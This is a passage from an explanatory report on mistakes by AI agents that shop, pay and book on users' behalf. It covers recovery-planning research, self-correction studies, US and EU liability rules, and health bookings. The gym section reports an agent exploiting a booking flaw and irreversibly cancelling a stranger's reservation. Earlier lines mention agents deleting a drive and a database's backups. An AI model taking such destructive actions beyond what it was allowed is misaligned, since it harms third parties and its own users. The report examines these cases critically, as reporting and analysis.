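Wang and colleagues point out that an instruction typed into a conversation is a request that the agent weighs against others, and that it doesn't physically prevent anything. When people in the incidents they describe did regain control, they usually did so from outside the conversation. For a web agent, that could mean closing its browser session or ending its login from the bank's own app. Freezing a card may stop another purchase, but not a transfer from savings.

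### The stranger on the waiting list

In another case, a stranger lost a place in a queue after an Australian man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to book popular morning gym classes. The agent found a security flaw and booked classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tried to cancel the reservation of the person in first place and reported that the cancellation "actually went through", according to the technology publication Information Age. Andrew moved up to third. When he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

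The agent called the cancellation a test but ran it on the live booking system, so it was a committing action. The system reportedly didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, yet the agent could find no way to restore the person's booking. It might have discovered this if it had looked for a way to undo a cancellation before making one.

The main evidence for the story is Andrew's own account, and many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest leading models usually refuse to do such things.

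In response to the news report, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, recommended that people review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other users (ASD, 2026). Approval would have helped here only if Andrew had seen that the agent was about to remove someone. The person who lost the place had no approval prompt and no log of the agent's actions.

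### What the action leaves intact

Undoing an action requires something to restore from, which the action itself may have destroyed. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent that cleared the drive used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database, and the gym's waiting list had advanced. A developer therefore can't make every action reversible by adding an "Undo" button to the agent afterwards.

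Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can move emails to the trash but not empty it leaves a copy of each one. An agent that can only schedule payments for the next day gives the user some time to cancel.

The argument fits files and queues better than money. A bank records each transfer, and a recipient can correct a mistaken $1,200 payment by sending back the same amount. The usual obstacle is getting the recipient to cooperate or forcing them to return the money. Nobody can restore a lost place in a gym class after the class has taken place, although the gym could offer the person another class.

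### Recovery as a planning problem

The agent that made a mistake might also help repair it. In a paper on how it should do so, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, treat recovery as a path from a harmful state of the computer to a safe one. The path is a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*:

*τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ)

It starts in the harmful state *s*₀ and must end in a safe state *s*ₙ, meaning one where the agent has repaired or reduced the harm as far as possible. Many paths may qualify, so each gets a score *R*(*τ*) for how well it matches what people want from a recovery. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected score:

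Maximise the average of *R*(*τ*), provided that *s*ₙ is safe

Suppose the agent pays the $1,200 card balance twice, so $2,400 leaves the user's savings. The user can reach one safe state by cancelling a payment and another by getting a refund from the card company. Leaving the extra $1,200 on the card account to cover future purchases may also be acceptable. The score has to reflect which of these the user prefers and how much trouble each involves.

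The formal problem assumes that something else has already detected the harm, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. With real payments, a second transfer can go through while the agent does nothing, and the card company may refuse a refund, so a plan that was right when the agent made it may be wrong a minute later.

### How people judge a recovery plan

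To find out what *R* should reward, Li and colleagues used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm. Twenty people with programming skills imagined that the harm had happened to them, compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. From 40 such comparisons, the researchers identified eight qualities that mattered. The table applies them to the duplicate payment.

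| Quality | Question about the duplicate payment |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does the plan deal with every effect, including other bills that savings can no longer cover? |
| Focus | Does it leave unrelated payments alone? |
| Likelihood of success | Will the bank still accept a cancellation? |
| Speed | Can the user get the money back before the rent is due? |
| Long-term resolution | Does it keep the agent from paying twice next month? |
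| Avoiding side harms | Could it cancel both payments by mistake? |
| Communication | Does the user learn exactly what happened? |
| Autonomy | Does the user choose between a refund and a credit? |

A further 230 people then rated plans on these qualities and picked a winner from each pair, which produced 1,130 judgments. To work out which qualities influenced the choices, the researchers fitted this formula:

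Chance of choosing a plan = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*₈*x*₈))

Here *x*₁ to *x*₈ are the ratings, each from 1 to 5, and each *β* shows how much one more point on the corresponding quality changes the odds of choosing the plan. If a *β* were 0.4, an extra point would multiply the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

Overall, people preferred fast, tightly focused plans, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. Communication and autonomy mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in those about city traffic.

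People often disagreed about the same two plans. On 130 pairs that two people judged separately, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though careless answers or unclear scenarios could also lower the score. In either case, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a plan that a particular user would not.

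### Testing the plans

The researchers built two systems on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each system works in three steps:

1. Claude proposes ten recovery plans.
2. A second model chooses the best one.
3. The agent carries out the chosen plan, adapting it if something unexpected happens.

The systems differ only in the second step. In one, GPT-4.1 compares every pair of plans using the eight qualities, and the plan with the most wins goes forward. In the other, a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments scores each plan. It can learn, for instance, that speed matters more in some situations than in others, without a hand-written rule.

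The test, BackBench, has 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop, with limits of either 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. A good recovery means deleting the message, checking who still has access, sharing the file in the right channel and telling the people involved about the mistake.

People then compared full recordings of how two systems had handled the same task. The researchers turned these choices into ratings like those in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that people prefer one system:

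Chance of preferring the higher-rated system = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The system with the trained model rated 120 points above Claude alone, which means people would prefer its recovery to Claude's about 67 percent of the time. The system that used GPT-4.1 rated 75 points above Claude alone, and people would prefer its recovery 61 percent of the time. Both differences were statistically significant, and the advantage was greatest with the 15-step limit. It is less clear that training on human judgments works better than giving a model the list of qualities, because an automated judge ranked those two systems in the opposite order.

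These results don't show how often any system repaired the harm. If two agents both fail to recover a deleted file, people may still prefer the one that explains the loss clearly. The study therefore supports comparing several plans before acting, but not leaving an agent to fix a duplicate payment alone.

### When agents correct themselves

Agents sometimes correct their own errors. *When to Intervene* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and found 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Agents corrected 725 of the errors, or 52 percent, without outside help.

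| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Corrected without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The low figure for web tasks doesn't prove that websites make correction harder. A different kind of agent did those tasks, and the recordings had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some corrections. Current models may correct more of their errors than these older ones.

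Agents that corrected themselves took a median of two steps to do so on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few corrections took far longer, up to 78 steps. In one flight search, the agent typed "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

Agents were also more likely to correct an error if they had already corrected one of the same type in that run. They corrected 76 percent of later errors of the same type and 48 percent of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned from the first correction, but some types of error may also be easier to correct than others.

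Correcting only some errors seemed to help little. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they corrected every error, compared with 18 percent of those in which they corrected some and 21 percent of those in which they corrected none. Similarly, a payment would still fail if the agent corrected the amount but left the wrong payee.

Interrupting an agent that is about to correct itself wastes the user's time, so the researchers built a tool to predict which errors the agent would fail to correct. The tool's input is the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. In tests on desktop tasks, it identified 59 to 75 percent of the uncorrected errors, depending on the agent's model. About seven in ten of its warnings were correct.

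Duan and colleagues recommend getting outside help for errors that the agent probably won't correct, and giving the agent time to correct the rest. This is reasonable, but they didn't test whether help would have fixed the errors that the agent left uncorrected.

For transactions, the number of steps left before the committing action also matters. Suppose an agent selects the wrong account two steps before it clicks "Pay". The web agent in the study corrected a third of its errors, and at most half of those corrections came within two steps. If the same rates applied here, the agent would correct the account in time in at most about 16 percent of cases. The user should therefore stop it immediately, though waiting would be sensible if the agent had only opened the wrong menu.

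### A payment sent twice

In the earlier example of a duplicate card payment, the user has $1,200 too little in savings and may have overpaid the card by $1,200. The recovery could go in this order.

| Step | What the agent may do | What needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop all further payments | Stop submitting and retrying | End the agent's session if it continues |
| 2. Establish what happened | Report the times, amounts and reference numbers | Read the report |
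| 3. Look up both payments | Read the bank's list and the card account | Confirm in the bank's own app that there are two |
| 4. Cancel one payment, if the bank still allows it | Find the cancellation page and the deadline | Choose the payment and cancel it |
| 5. Check that the other payment will arrive by Friday | Read its status | Confirm it with the card company |
| 6. Protect other bills | Work out which ones savings can no longer cover | Move money or postpone a bill |
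| 7. Deal with any surplus on the card | Draft a refund request | Choose a refund or a credit, and send the request |
| 8. Confirm the result | Check later for the refund | Compare the final balances |

The agent's share of the work is mostly reading, calculating and drafting, which Hsu and colleagues place at the safe end of their scale. Li and colleagues' automated judge similarly treats read-only investigation as having little impact, but marks an agent down for making financial transactions or sending emails from the user's account without explicit permission.

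The user should carry out or explicitly approve the cancellation because it is a committing action too. Two entries in a bank's list don't always mean two payments, since a bank may briefly show the same payment as both pending and complete. In that case, an agent that cancels one entry could leave the card unpaid on Friday. But if the user waits too long, it may be too late to cancel. If the entries have different reference numbers, and one payment has gone through while the other is still pending, the user can reasonably cancel the pending one immediately.

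A request to cancel or refund a payment can time out, just as the payment itself can. Repeating a request to cancel a payment identified by its number is usually harmless, because the bank can cancel that payment only once. But if the agent has paid a $1,200 card balance twice, repeating the request to refund the extra payment might produce two refunds and leave the balance unpaid. The agent should therefore check the status of the first request and ask the user before sending another.

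An agent also shouldn't try to reverse the payment by improvising a new one. For example, it might move $1,200 from the card back to savings as a cash advance, and card companies often charge a fee and interest on cash advances. If the ordinary refund request fails, the user may have to ask the bank for help.

The choice in step 7 depends on the user's circumstances. Someone who needs the $1,200 for rent on Monday will probably want it back as soon as possible, and may have to borrow in the meantime. Someone who spends that much on the card every month might prefer to leave it there to cover the next bill.

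## Who bears the loss from a wrong payment or purchase

If a shop takes back the wrong shoes, or a card company refunds a $1,200 overpayment, the user loses little more than time. Otherwise the user has to try to recover the money through a merchant, a bank, a court or some other third party. In the US, a user who gave an agent access to an account usually has a weak claim against the bank, because the law treats the agent's payment much like one made by a relative who borrowed the card. Return policies and private guarantees cover some of these losses.

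### What different errors cost

Few public cases of mistaken transactions by agents include an amount, and those amounts are small. The larger figures come from simulations or invented examples. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, includes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy "the new Nikes" and buys a counterfeit pair for $10,000.

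| Error | What the user can lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goods | The price and fees, less any refund | Operator's $31.43 egg order |
| Repeated charges | Every charge the user did not want | Albergotti's bill of just under $500 |
| Wrong payee or amount | Up to the whole payment, plus late or overdraft fees | Simulations, such as the $21,320 overpayment in Bank-World |
| Unwanted trade | Any fall in price before the user sells, plus fees and tax | Hypothetical examples |
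| Incorrect tax return | Overpaid tax, or penalties and interest | Calculation tests |

The loss from a mistaken trade depends on how the price moves before the user sells. If an agent buys 100 shares at $50 each when the user wanted $100 worth, the user owns $4,900 of unwanted shares. If the price then falls 4 percent, they lose $196 on those shares, but if it rises, they make money. Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic payments, generally excludes securities purchases through a broker, so the user would have to rely on the broker's terms and on securities law.

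Taxpayers are responsible for the figures on their tax returns, no matter who entered them. If the correct tax is $20,000 and the return shows $14,000, the $6,000 shortfall is large enough for a 20 percent penalty of $1,200, plus interest. Some makers of tax software promise to pay penalties caused by their software's calculation errors, but that promise probably wouldn't cover a number that the user's agent entered wrongly.

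### Bank transfers and debit cards

Regulation E covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases. It would apply to the $1,200 payment from savings, even though the money goes to a credit card company. When a transfer is unauthorised, the user is liable for at most $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised.

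Three questions determine whether an agent's payment counts as unauthorised:

1. Did a person other than the consumer start the transfer, without actual authority and without any benefit to the consumer? This is the basic definition, which GPO (2014), the US government's publisher, prints in full.
2. Did the consumer give that person the "access device"? The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes the definition of this term, which includes a card, a code or any other means of access to the account. If the consumer did, the transfer normally counts as authorised.
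3. Had the consumer already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised? If so, the transfer is unauthorised after all.

A user who signs in to the bank for an agent has probably given it a means of access. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is fully liable for transfers by a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, until the consumer notifies the bank. By analogy, a user who told the agent to pay "no more than $1,200" could not make the bank refund a $12,000 payment.

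Lawyers disagree about how strong this analogy is. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether the exception applies to AI agents, while a law-firm alert on Mondaq calls the matter largely settled in the bank's favour. The disagreement may make little difference to the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user started the transfer, so the transfer fails the first test. If the company behind the agent is the "person", the transfer fails the second test because the user gave that company access.

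The user's best argument may be that they never gave the agent access to the account it used. The journalist in the egg purchase, for example, might have argued that they never gave the agent access to the cards saved in the grocery accounts.

Telling the bank that the agent may no longer make payments ends the user's liability for later transfers, but turning off the agent in its own settings may not. Suppose an agent sends $1,200 to the wrong company on Monday, the user notifies the bank on Tuesday, and the agent pays again on Wednesday. The user is probably liable for Monday's payment but not for Wednesday's.

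Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer (CFPB, *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*). The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) suggests that banks could therefore end up covering agents' mistakes. However, CFPB's commentary on investigations suggests a narrower meaning of "incorrect" (*Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*). When a customer disputes a shop purchase, for example, the bank may compare the transfer amount with the sales receipt. If an agent mistakenly entered $12,000 and the bank sent $12,000, the bank's records would show no error.

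This distinction matters most for duplicate payments. If the agent clicked "Pay" once and the bank sent the money twice, the bank made the error and must correct it. If the agent clicked twice, the bank followed two separate instructions. The user may not know which happened, so it makes sense to report the duplicate either way and keep the agent's record of its actions.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, with a similar exception. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable when that person exceeds their authority, until the cardholder notifies the card company.

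Use is also authorised if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe the person had permission. Courts decide this under the ordinary law of agency, according to the appeals court decisions published by FindLaw and *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, published by Justia. Those cases involved people, not software, using someone else's card. Still, a shop can't see a $100 limit that the user mentioned only to the AI agent, so the limit would hardly change what the shop could reasonably believe.

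Keeping the goods may weaken the user's claim further, because use counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder receives no benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which the court held that a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account could not claim unauthorised use.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge as a "billing error". Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, this includes a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, for example by sending the wrong quantity. The user doesn't have to contact the shop first. But if an agent orders 12 items instead of 2 and the shop delivers 12, the shop has delivered as agreed, so the user has no obvious billing error to report.

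Some users may win such disputes anyway. According to the law-firm alert on Mondaq, people who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a delivery failure, and the merchant usually bears the loss if the card company accepts that claim.

The two regulations set different deadlines.

| | Regulation E: bank transfers and debit cards | Regulation Z: credit cards |
|---|---|---|
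| Reporting the error | By phone or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows it | In writing, within 60 days of the first statement that shows it |
| First response | A decision within 10 business days, or a temporary credit if the bank needs longer | An acknowledgement within 30 days |
| Final decision | Usually within 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases | Within two full billing cycles and no later than 90 days |
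| The money in the meantime | The user can spend the temporary credit, but the bank may take it back if it finds no error | The user may withhold the disputed amount |

A user who disputes a $130 purchase on a $1,200 credit card bill can withhold the $130 and pay $1,070 until the card company decides. An agent with a standing instruction to pay the full balance would pay the disputed $130 too, so the user should change the instruction when they report the error.

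### Wire transfers

Wires, which people often use for large sums such as house deposits, fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws that is nearly identical across the US. Under Article 4A, a bank and a customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. According to Mondaq, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The same would apply to a wire sent by an agent that signs in with the user's login and passes these checks.

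Section 4A-205 covers payments to the wrong recipient, payments that are too large and accidental duplicates. The customer does not have to pay for such an error if the bank had agreed to a procedure for detecting it, the customer or someone acting for the customer followed the procedure, and the bank would have caught the error if it had followed the procedure too. For example, a business and its bank might agree that the bank will call before sending any wire over $10,000. Probably few consumers have such an agreement, so the provision would seldom help them.

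If an agent gets one digit of an account number wrong, the receiving bank can usually deposit the payment using the number alone, provided it doesn't know that the name on the payment belongs to a different account. The user then has to recover the money from whoever received it.

### Three errors under the US rules

The table shows how these rules would apply to an agent that had the user's permission to make payments. No court seems to have ruled on these outcomes for AI agents, so they are predictions.

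| Error | Bank transfer or debit card | Credit card | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item | No refund from the bank, because it paid as instructed | No billing error if the shop sent what the agent ordered | The payment binds the user |
| The agent pays twice | The bank corrects a duplicate that it caused, but not two instructions from the agent | The user can dispute a double charge for one order, but not two orders | The bank bears its own duplicate, but the agent's duplicate usually binds the user |
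| The agent exceeds a stated limit | The user is liable until they notify the bank | The user is liable until they notify the card company | The payment binds the user if the bank followed its security procedure |

An agent that chooses the payment method also determines which of these rights the user has. If a shop never sends a $300 order, a user who paid by credit card can withhold the money, while one who paid by debit card has to wait for a refund or temporary credit. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to favour newer payment systems, such as stablecoins (digital currencies tied to a currency like the dollar). These systems may be cheaper than cards but lack equivalent protections. The association has an interest in this comparison because its members earn money from cards, but users could still lose protections if an agent picks the cheapest method without telling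 them.

### Mistakes in automated contracts

An agent's order can bind its user, so a user who argues that a mistaken order never created a valid contract with the shop may not succeed. Most states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The Consumer Bankers Association points out that under this law, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

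Section 10 of UETA allows an individual to cancel some mistakes made while dealing with another party's software. The individual must meet several conditions:

- The software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error.
- They notify the other party promptly after discovering it.
- They return the goods or follow the other party's reasonable instructions.
- They have not used or benefited from the goods.

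The provision fits the case of a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that accepts the order immediately. It fits less well when the user's own agent types 11, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual". UETA generally treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, so a user could argue that the agent's error is legally their own. That argument would make it easier for the user to invoke section 10 but harder to claim that the agent acted without authority.

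Even if a court accepted the argument, most shops show an order summary before the final click. The agent had a chance to correct the quantity there, although the user never saw the page. Section 10 would probably help most with one-click purchases, where neither the agent nor the user had that chance.

The ordinary law of mistake applies to cases outside section 10. A mistake by only one side usually cancels a contract only in limited circumstances, such as when the other side knew or should have known about it. A shop might be expected to question a household order for 1,200 toothbrushes, but not one for 12.

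### European rules

Under the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they often don't need to prove a mistake. The seller refunds the price and standard delivery, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. If an agent buys shoes in the wrong size for €90 plus €5 delivery, and the return costs €7, the user loses €7. US federal law has no such general right for online purchases, so an American buyer depends on the shop's policy.

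The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, custom-made goods, or hotel rooms and event tickets for specific dates. It probably wouldn't have covered the egg order or a hotel booking for the wrong weekend.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund an unauthorised transaction by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or more if they were grossly negligent, and has up to 13 months to report the transaction. But a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way they agreed with the bank, so agent users face much the same difficulty as in the US.

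European law does more to catch errors before payment. For many online payments, the customer must confirm their identity with two separate factors, and the confirmation must be tied to the exact amount and payee. This gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has entered the wrong amount. A user who approves the payment anyway will find it hard to claim later that it was unauthorised.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer in euros. This check should expose many mistyped numbers. It would not reveal that the agent had paid the wrong one of the user's two credit cards, because the card company's name and account number would match.

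### What retailers' terms add

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), which the US retailer updated on 22 March, treat a purchase by a customer's authorised agent as one the customer authorised. The terms apply only to agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and prohibit others. Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside the permissions they gave. They can revoke its access in their account settings.

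Target's terms are somewhat unclear about agents that exceed their permissions. One passage treats the agent's actions as the customer's only when they are "within the scope of your approved permissions", but a later passage omits this condition. Target will judge disputes by the permissions in effect at the time, evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. A $100 limit that the customer set in the account would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a limit would count if the customer only mentioned it to the agent in conversation.

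Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, interprets Target's terms as requiring customers to pay even if the agent orders the wrong items, but a company spokesperson quoted in the article confirmed that they can return these purchases under the standard policy. The terms therefore matter most when the goods can't be returned or the customer notices the mistake too late. Walmart warns customers to check purchases made with its assistant because the assistant can misunderstand them.

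Target wrote its own terms partly because the technical standards for agent payments don't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility*. A standard can specify how an agent proves that it is allowed to use a card without assigning responsibility for such a loss.

### Card networks and purchase protection

Visa requires companies that let agents make payments to register with its network. They must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records, according to Mondaq. These duties make errors less likely and easier to prove, but meeting them does not by itself oblige a company to refund the user. A company that meets them may avoid fines from Visa but still face a claim from the user.

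Mastercard, which uses tokens to tie an agent to an individual user, has publicly asked whether the retailer, the developer or the user should pay when an agent buys the wrong item. It says the standards that would settle this are still being developed. Card networks usually promise that customers have no liability for unauthorised charges, but that promise may not cover a mistaken purchase, because the purchase may count as authorised.

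Fortune (2026) reported that American Express announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents in April 2026, when few people were shopping through agents. An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry had not yet worked out what to do when the agent, rather than the merchant or the cardholder, makes a mistake.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) describes the protection as a future benefit and lists its main conditions:

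- The user pays with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered and uses the company's tools for developers.
- The agent sends American Express the purchase instruction that the user confirmed.
- The purchase differs from that instruction.
- The user has first tried to return the item, where possible.

If the company accepts the claim, it covers the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused. It may refuse if it can't verify the instruction, for example because the user asked for something "really nice". An executive told This Week in Fintech that the company stores the instruction when the agent sends it, so it can compare the instruction with the purchase.

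Suppose a user confirms an instruction to buy one pair of size 10 black running shoes for under $100. The conditions suggest these results.

| What the agent buys | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A pair in size 9 | Covered, if the user can't get a refund from the shop |
| Two pairs | The second pair is covered on the same condition |
| A pair for $130 | Covered on the same condition |
| A pair that matches but feels uncomfortable | Not covered, because it follows the instruction |

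The protection therefore does little about silent assumptions. If the user never mentioned needing the shoes by Saturday, a pair that arrives on Monday still matches the instruction. The protection also wouldn't apply to the $1,200 payment from savings, which is a bank transfer, not a card purchase.

In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article describes no claims paid under this protection, so it is hard to judge how generously American Express applies the conditions.

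### Claims against the agent's provider

The user could also seek the money from the company that runs the agent. The statutes on payments don't settle such disputes, so courts would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The law-firm alert on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits, but leaves only one hour to clear customs, collect bags and check them in again. The user could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition of the request, while the company could point out that the user never stated it.

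Participants at a 2025 symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many users would pursue small claims. Users have little power to negotiate a provider's terms, which often require individual arbitration and so prevent people with similar losses from suing together. Product liability claims are also difficult, because that law usually covers injuries and damaged property rather than purely financial losses. A deception claim might be stronger if the provider advertised the agent as serving the user but concealed that it favoured certain merchants.

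No published court decision seems to have settled who pays for an ordinary mistake by a consumer's AI agent. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments, and considered new federal rules unlikely in the short term. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, urged a congressional committee to monitor how consumer law applies to agents. Regulators already have general powers over unfair and deceptive conduct. Four federal agencies warned in 2023 that companies' use of automated systems could break existing law, but their warning did not cover who pays for a mistaken purchase.

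### Arguments over who should pay

The hardest disputes are over purchases that another article on Mondaq calls "misauthorized", which are neither fraud nor ordinary regret. The user delegated something, a genuine agent acted, and the merchant had good reason to trust the order, but the result isn't what the user meant.

Users know best what they want, and they choose the agent and its limits. If they bear the loss, they have a reason to write clear instructions, set spending caps and check the results. But they can't make the model more accurate, and people often miss an agent's errors even when they look for them. Leaving every loss with users would also weaken the provider's incentive to fix errors that its customers seldom notice.

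Merchants could prevent some errors cheaply. Having to refund duplicate orders would give them a reason to add idempotency keys to their checkouts, and they might display the full price earlier if they also had to refund purchases based on misunderstandings. But a shop that sent exactly what the agent ordered has usually done nothing wrong, and it might respond to the extra cost by blocking agents. Small shops would suffer most because they have less power than large ones to pass the risk on by contract. Frequent disputes can also lead a merchant to lose its payment processor, according to Mondaq.

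Banks and card companies can spread losses over millions of customers. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the liability limits of 1978 with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments, and a similar guarantee might give them confidence in agents. Issuers that bore the loss would want to register reliable agents and watch for suspicious duplicate payments. But they see little of what an agent does before it pays, and might raise fees or refuse agents' payments. Customers with a full guarantee might also check less carefully.

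The agent's provider has the most direct control over mistakes, since it can test the model, decide when the agent asks for approval and keep a record of what the agent did. Liability would give the provider a financial reason to prevent wrong payments and false claims that a task is complete. It could also make the provider too cautious, so that the agent asks for approval at every step or refuses useful transactions. And a provider can't reasonably guarantee that the agent will follow preferences the user never expressed.

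Legal economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets 1 percent of $60 purchases wrong and nobody recovers the money, so the expected loss is 60 cents per purchase. The provider could halve the error rate for 10 cents per purchase, saving 30 cents. A user who spends a dollar's worth of time checking each purchase, and stops 90 percent of the errors, saves only 54 cents. For small purchases, it makes more sense to place the loss on the provider, which then has an incentive to prevent errors.

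For a $1,200 payment with the same error rate, the expected loss is $12. The provider's improvement alone saves $6 and the user's check alone saves $10.80, so each is worth its cost. Together they reduce the expected loss to 60 cents. A rule that put the whole loss on either the provider or the user would remove the other's incentive to reduce it.

One compromise is to make the provider pay when the agent departs from a recorded instruction, and leave the user with the cost of any details they didn't specify. American Express's protection makes a similar distinction, although the card company pays instead of the provider. The compromise would encourage users to state what matters to them and providers to follow it. But it could also discourage providers from having their agents ask about missing details, because each answer would add an instruction that the provider could be held to.

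The compromise also depends on who has to prove what the user told the agent to do. The provider usually holds the full record, while the user may have only a few screenshots. If the user had to prove the agent's mistake, a provider that kept poor records would win more disputes. Requiring the provider to produce the instruction, or pay if it can't, would give it a reason to keep good records. Regulation E already places a similar burden on banks, which must prove that a transfer was authorised.

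## Errors in health bookings, prescriptions, insurance and records

When a web agent makes a mistake with a health task, the harm is often a delay, such as three months without treatment. A refund can correct most mistaken purchases, but it can't make up for a delay in treatment, and there may be nothing to refund. One advantage health tasks have over payments is that a receptionist, pharmacist or clinician often handles the request before it affects the patient, and may notice the mistake.

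No published study seems to have measured how often an agent acting for a patient books the wrong appointment, requests the wrong refill or enters a false history in a patient portal, the website where a clinic's patients see their records and send requests. The nearest example of such an error is probably from OpenAI's early test of Operator, in which the agent set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Bedi and colleagues tested agents on work that hospital staff do, such as appealing against an insurer's refusal. The main source of numbers is a Utah pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. Other likely errors have to be inferred from how clinics, pharmacies and insurers work, and the table lists them for four common tasks.

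| Task | Field most likely to go wrong | Main harm | Who would probably notice first | When to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book or cancel care | Type of visit | Later treatment | Clinic staff, or the patient on arrival | Before the visit, while other slots are free |
| Request a refill | Which version of the medicine | Missed or wrong doses | The pharmacist, or the patient reading the label | Before the first dose |
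| Choose a health plan | Whether it covers the user's doctor and drugs | Up to a year of extra costs | The pharmacy or the doctor's office | Before an enrolment period ends |
| Enter history or symptoms | A required yes-or-no answer | Treatment based on false information | A clinician who asks again | Before anyone relies on it |

### Booking and cancelling care

A clinic's booking page may offer a new-patient visit, a follow-up, a video visit and an annual check-up. A user who asks an agent to "book me in about this mole as soon as possible" hasn't said which type of visit to book. If the agent takes the earliest slot, it may book a video visit when the doctor needs to examine the mole in person.

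The harm from a booking error depends mostly on when somebody notices it. Suppose an agent books the wrong type of visit on 1 March for 12 April, and the wait for any new appointment is six weeks. If a receptionist notices on 3 March, the patient can have the right visit around 14 April, two days late. If the doctor notices on 12 April, the right visit will be around 24 May, six weeks late. A receptionist can catch this error only by comparing the visit type with the reason for the visit. A wrong date would look normal to the staff, so the patient has to find it in the confirmation message.

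Cancelling an appointment can be hard to undo, because the clinic may give the slot to someone on its waiting list within minutes. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation had no way to restore it, and a patient's agent could have the same problem. An agent that moves an appointment should therefore book the new slot before it cancels the old one, or the patient could end up with neither. A patient who loses both can phone the clinic, which may be able to restore the old slot but usually doesn't have to.

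### Requesting a refill

A portal may list both an old and a new entry for the same medicine. Suppose a doctor has raised a patient's blood pressure tablets from 10 to 20 milligrams, and the patient asks an agent to "refill my blood pressure pills". If the agent picks the 10-milligram entry, the patient could take half the intended dose for three months. The pharmacist might notice that the dose recently changed, and the patient can see the wrong strength on the label. The best time to correct the error is before the patient leaves the pharmacy, because pharmacies generally can't resell medicine that a customer has taken home and often won't refund it.

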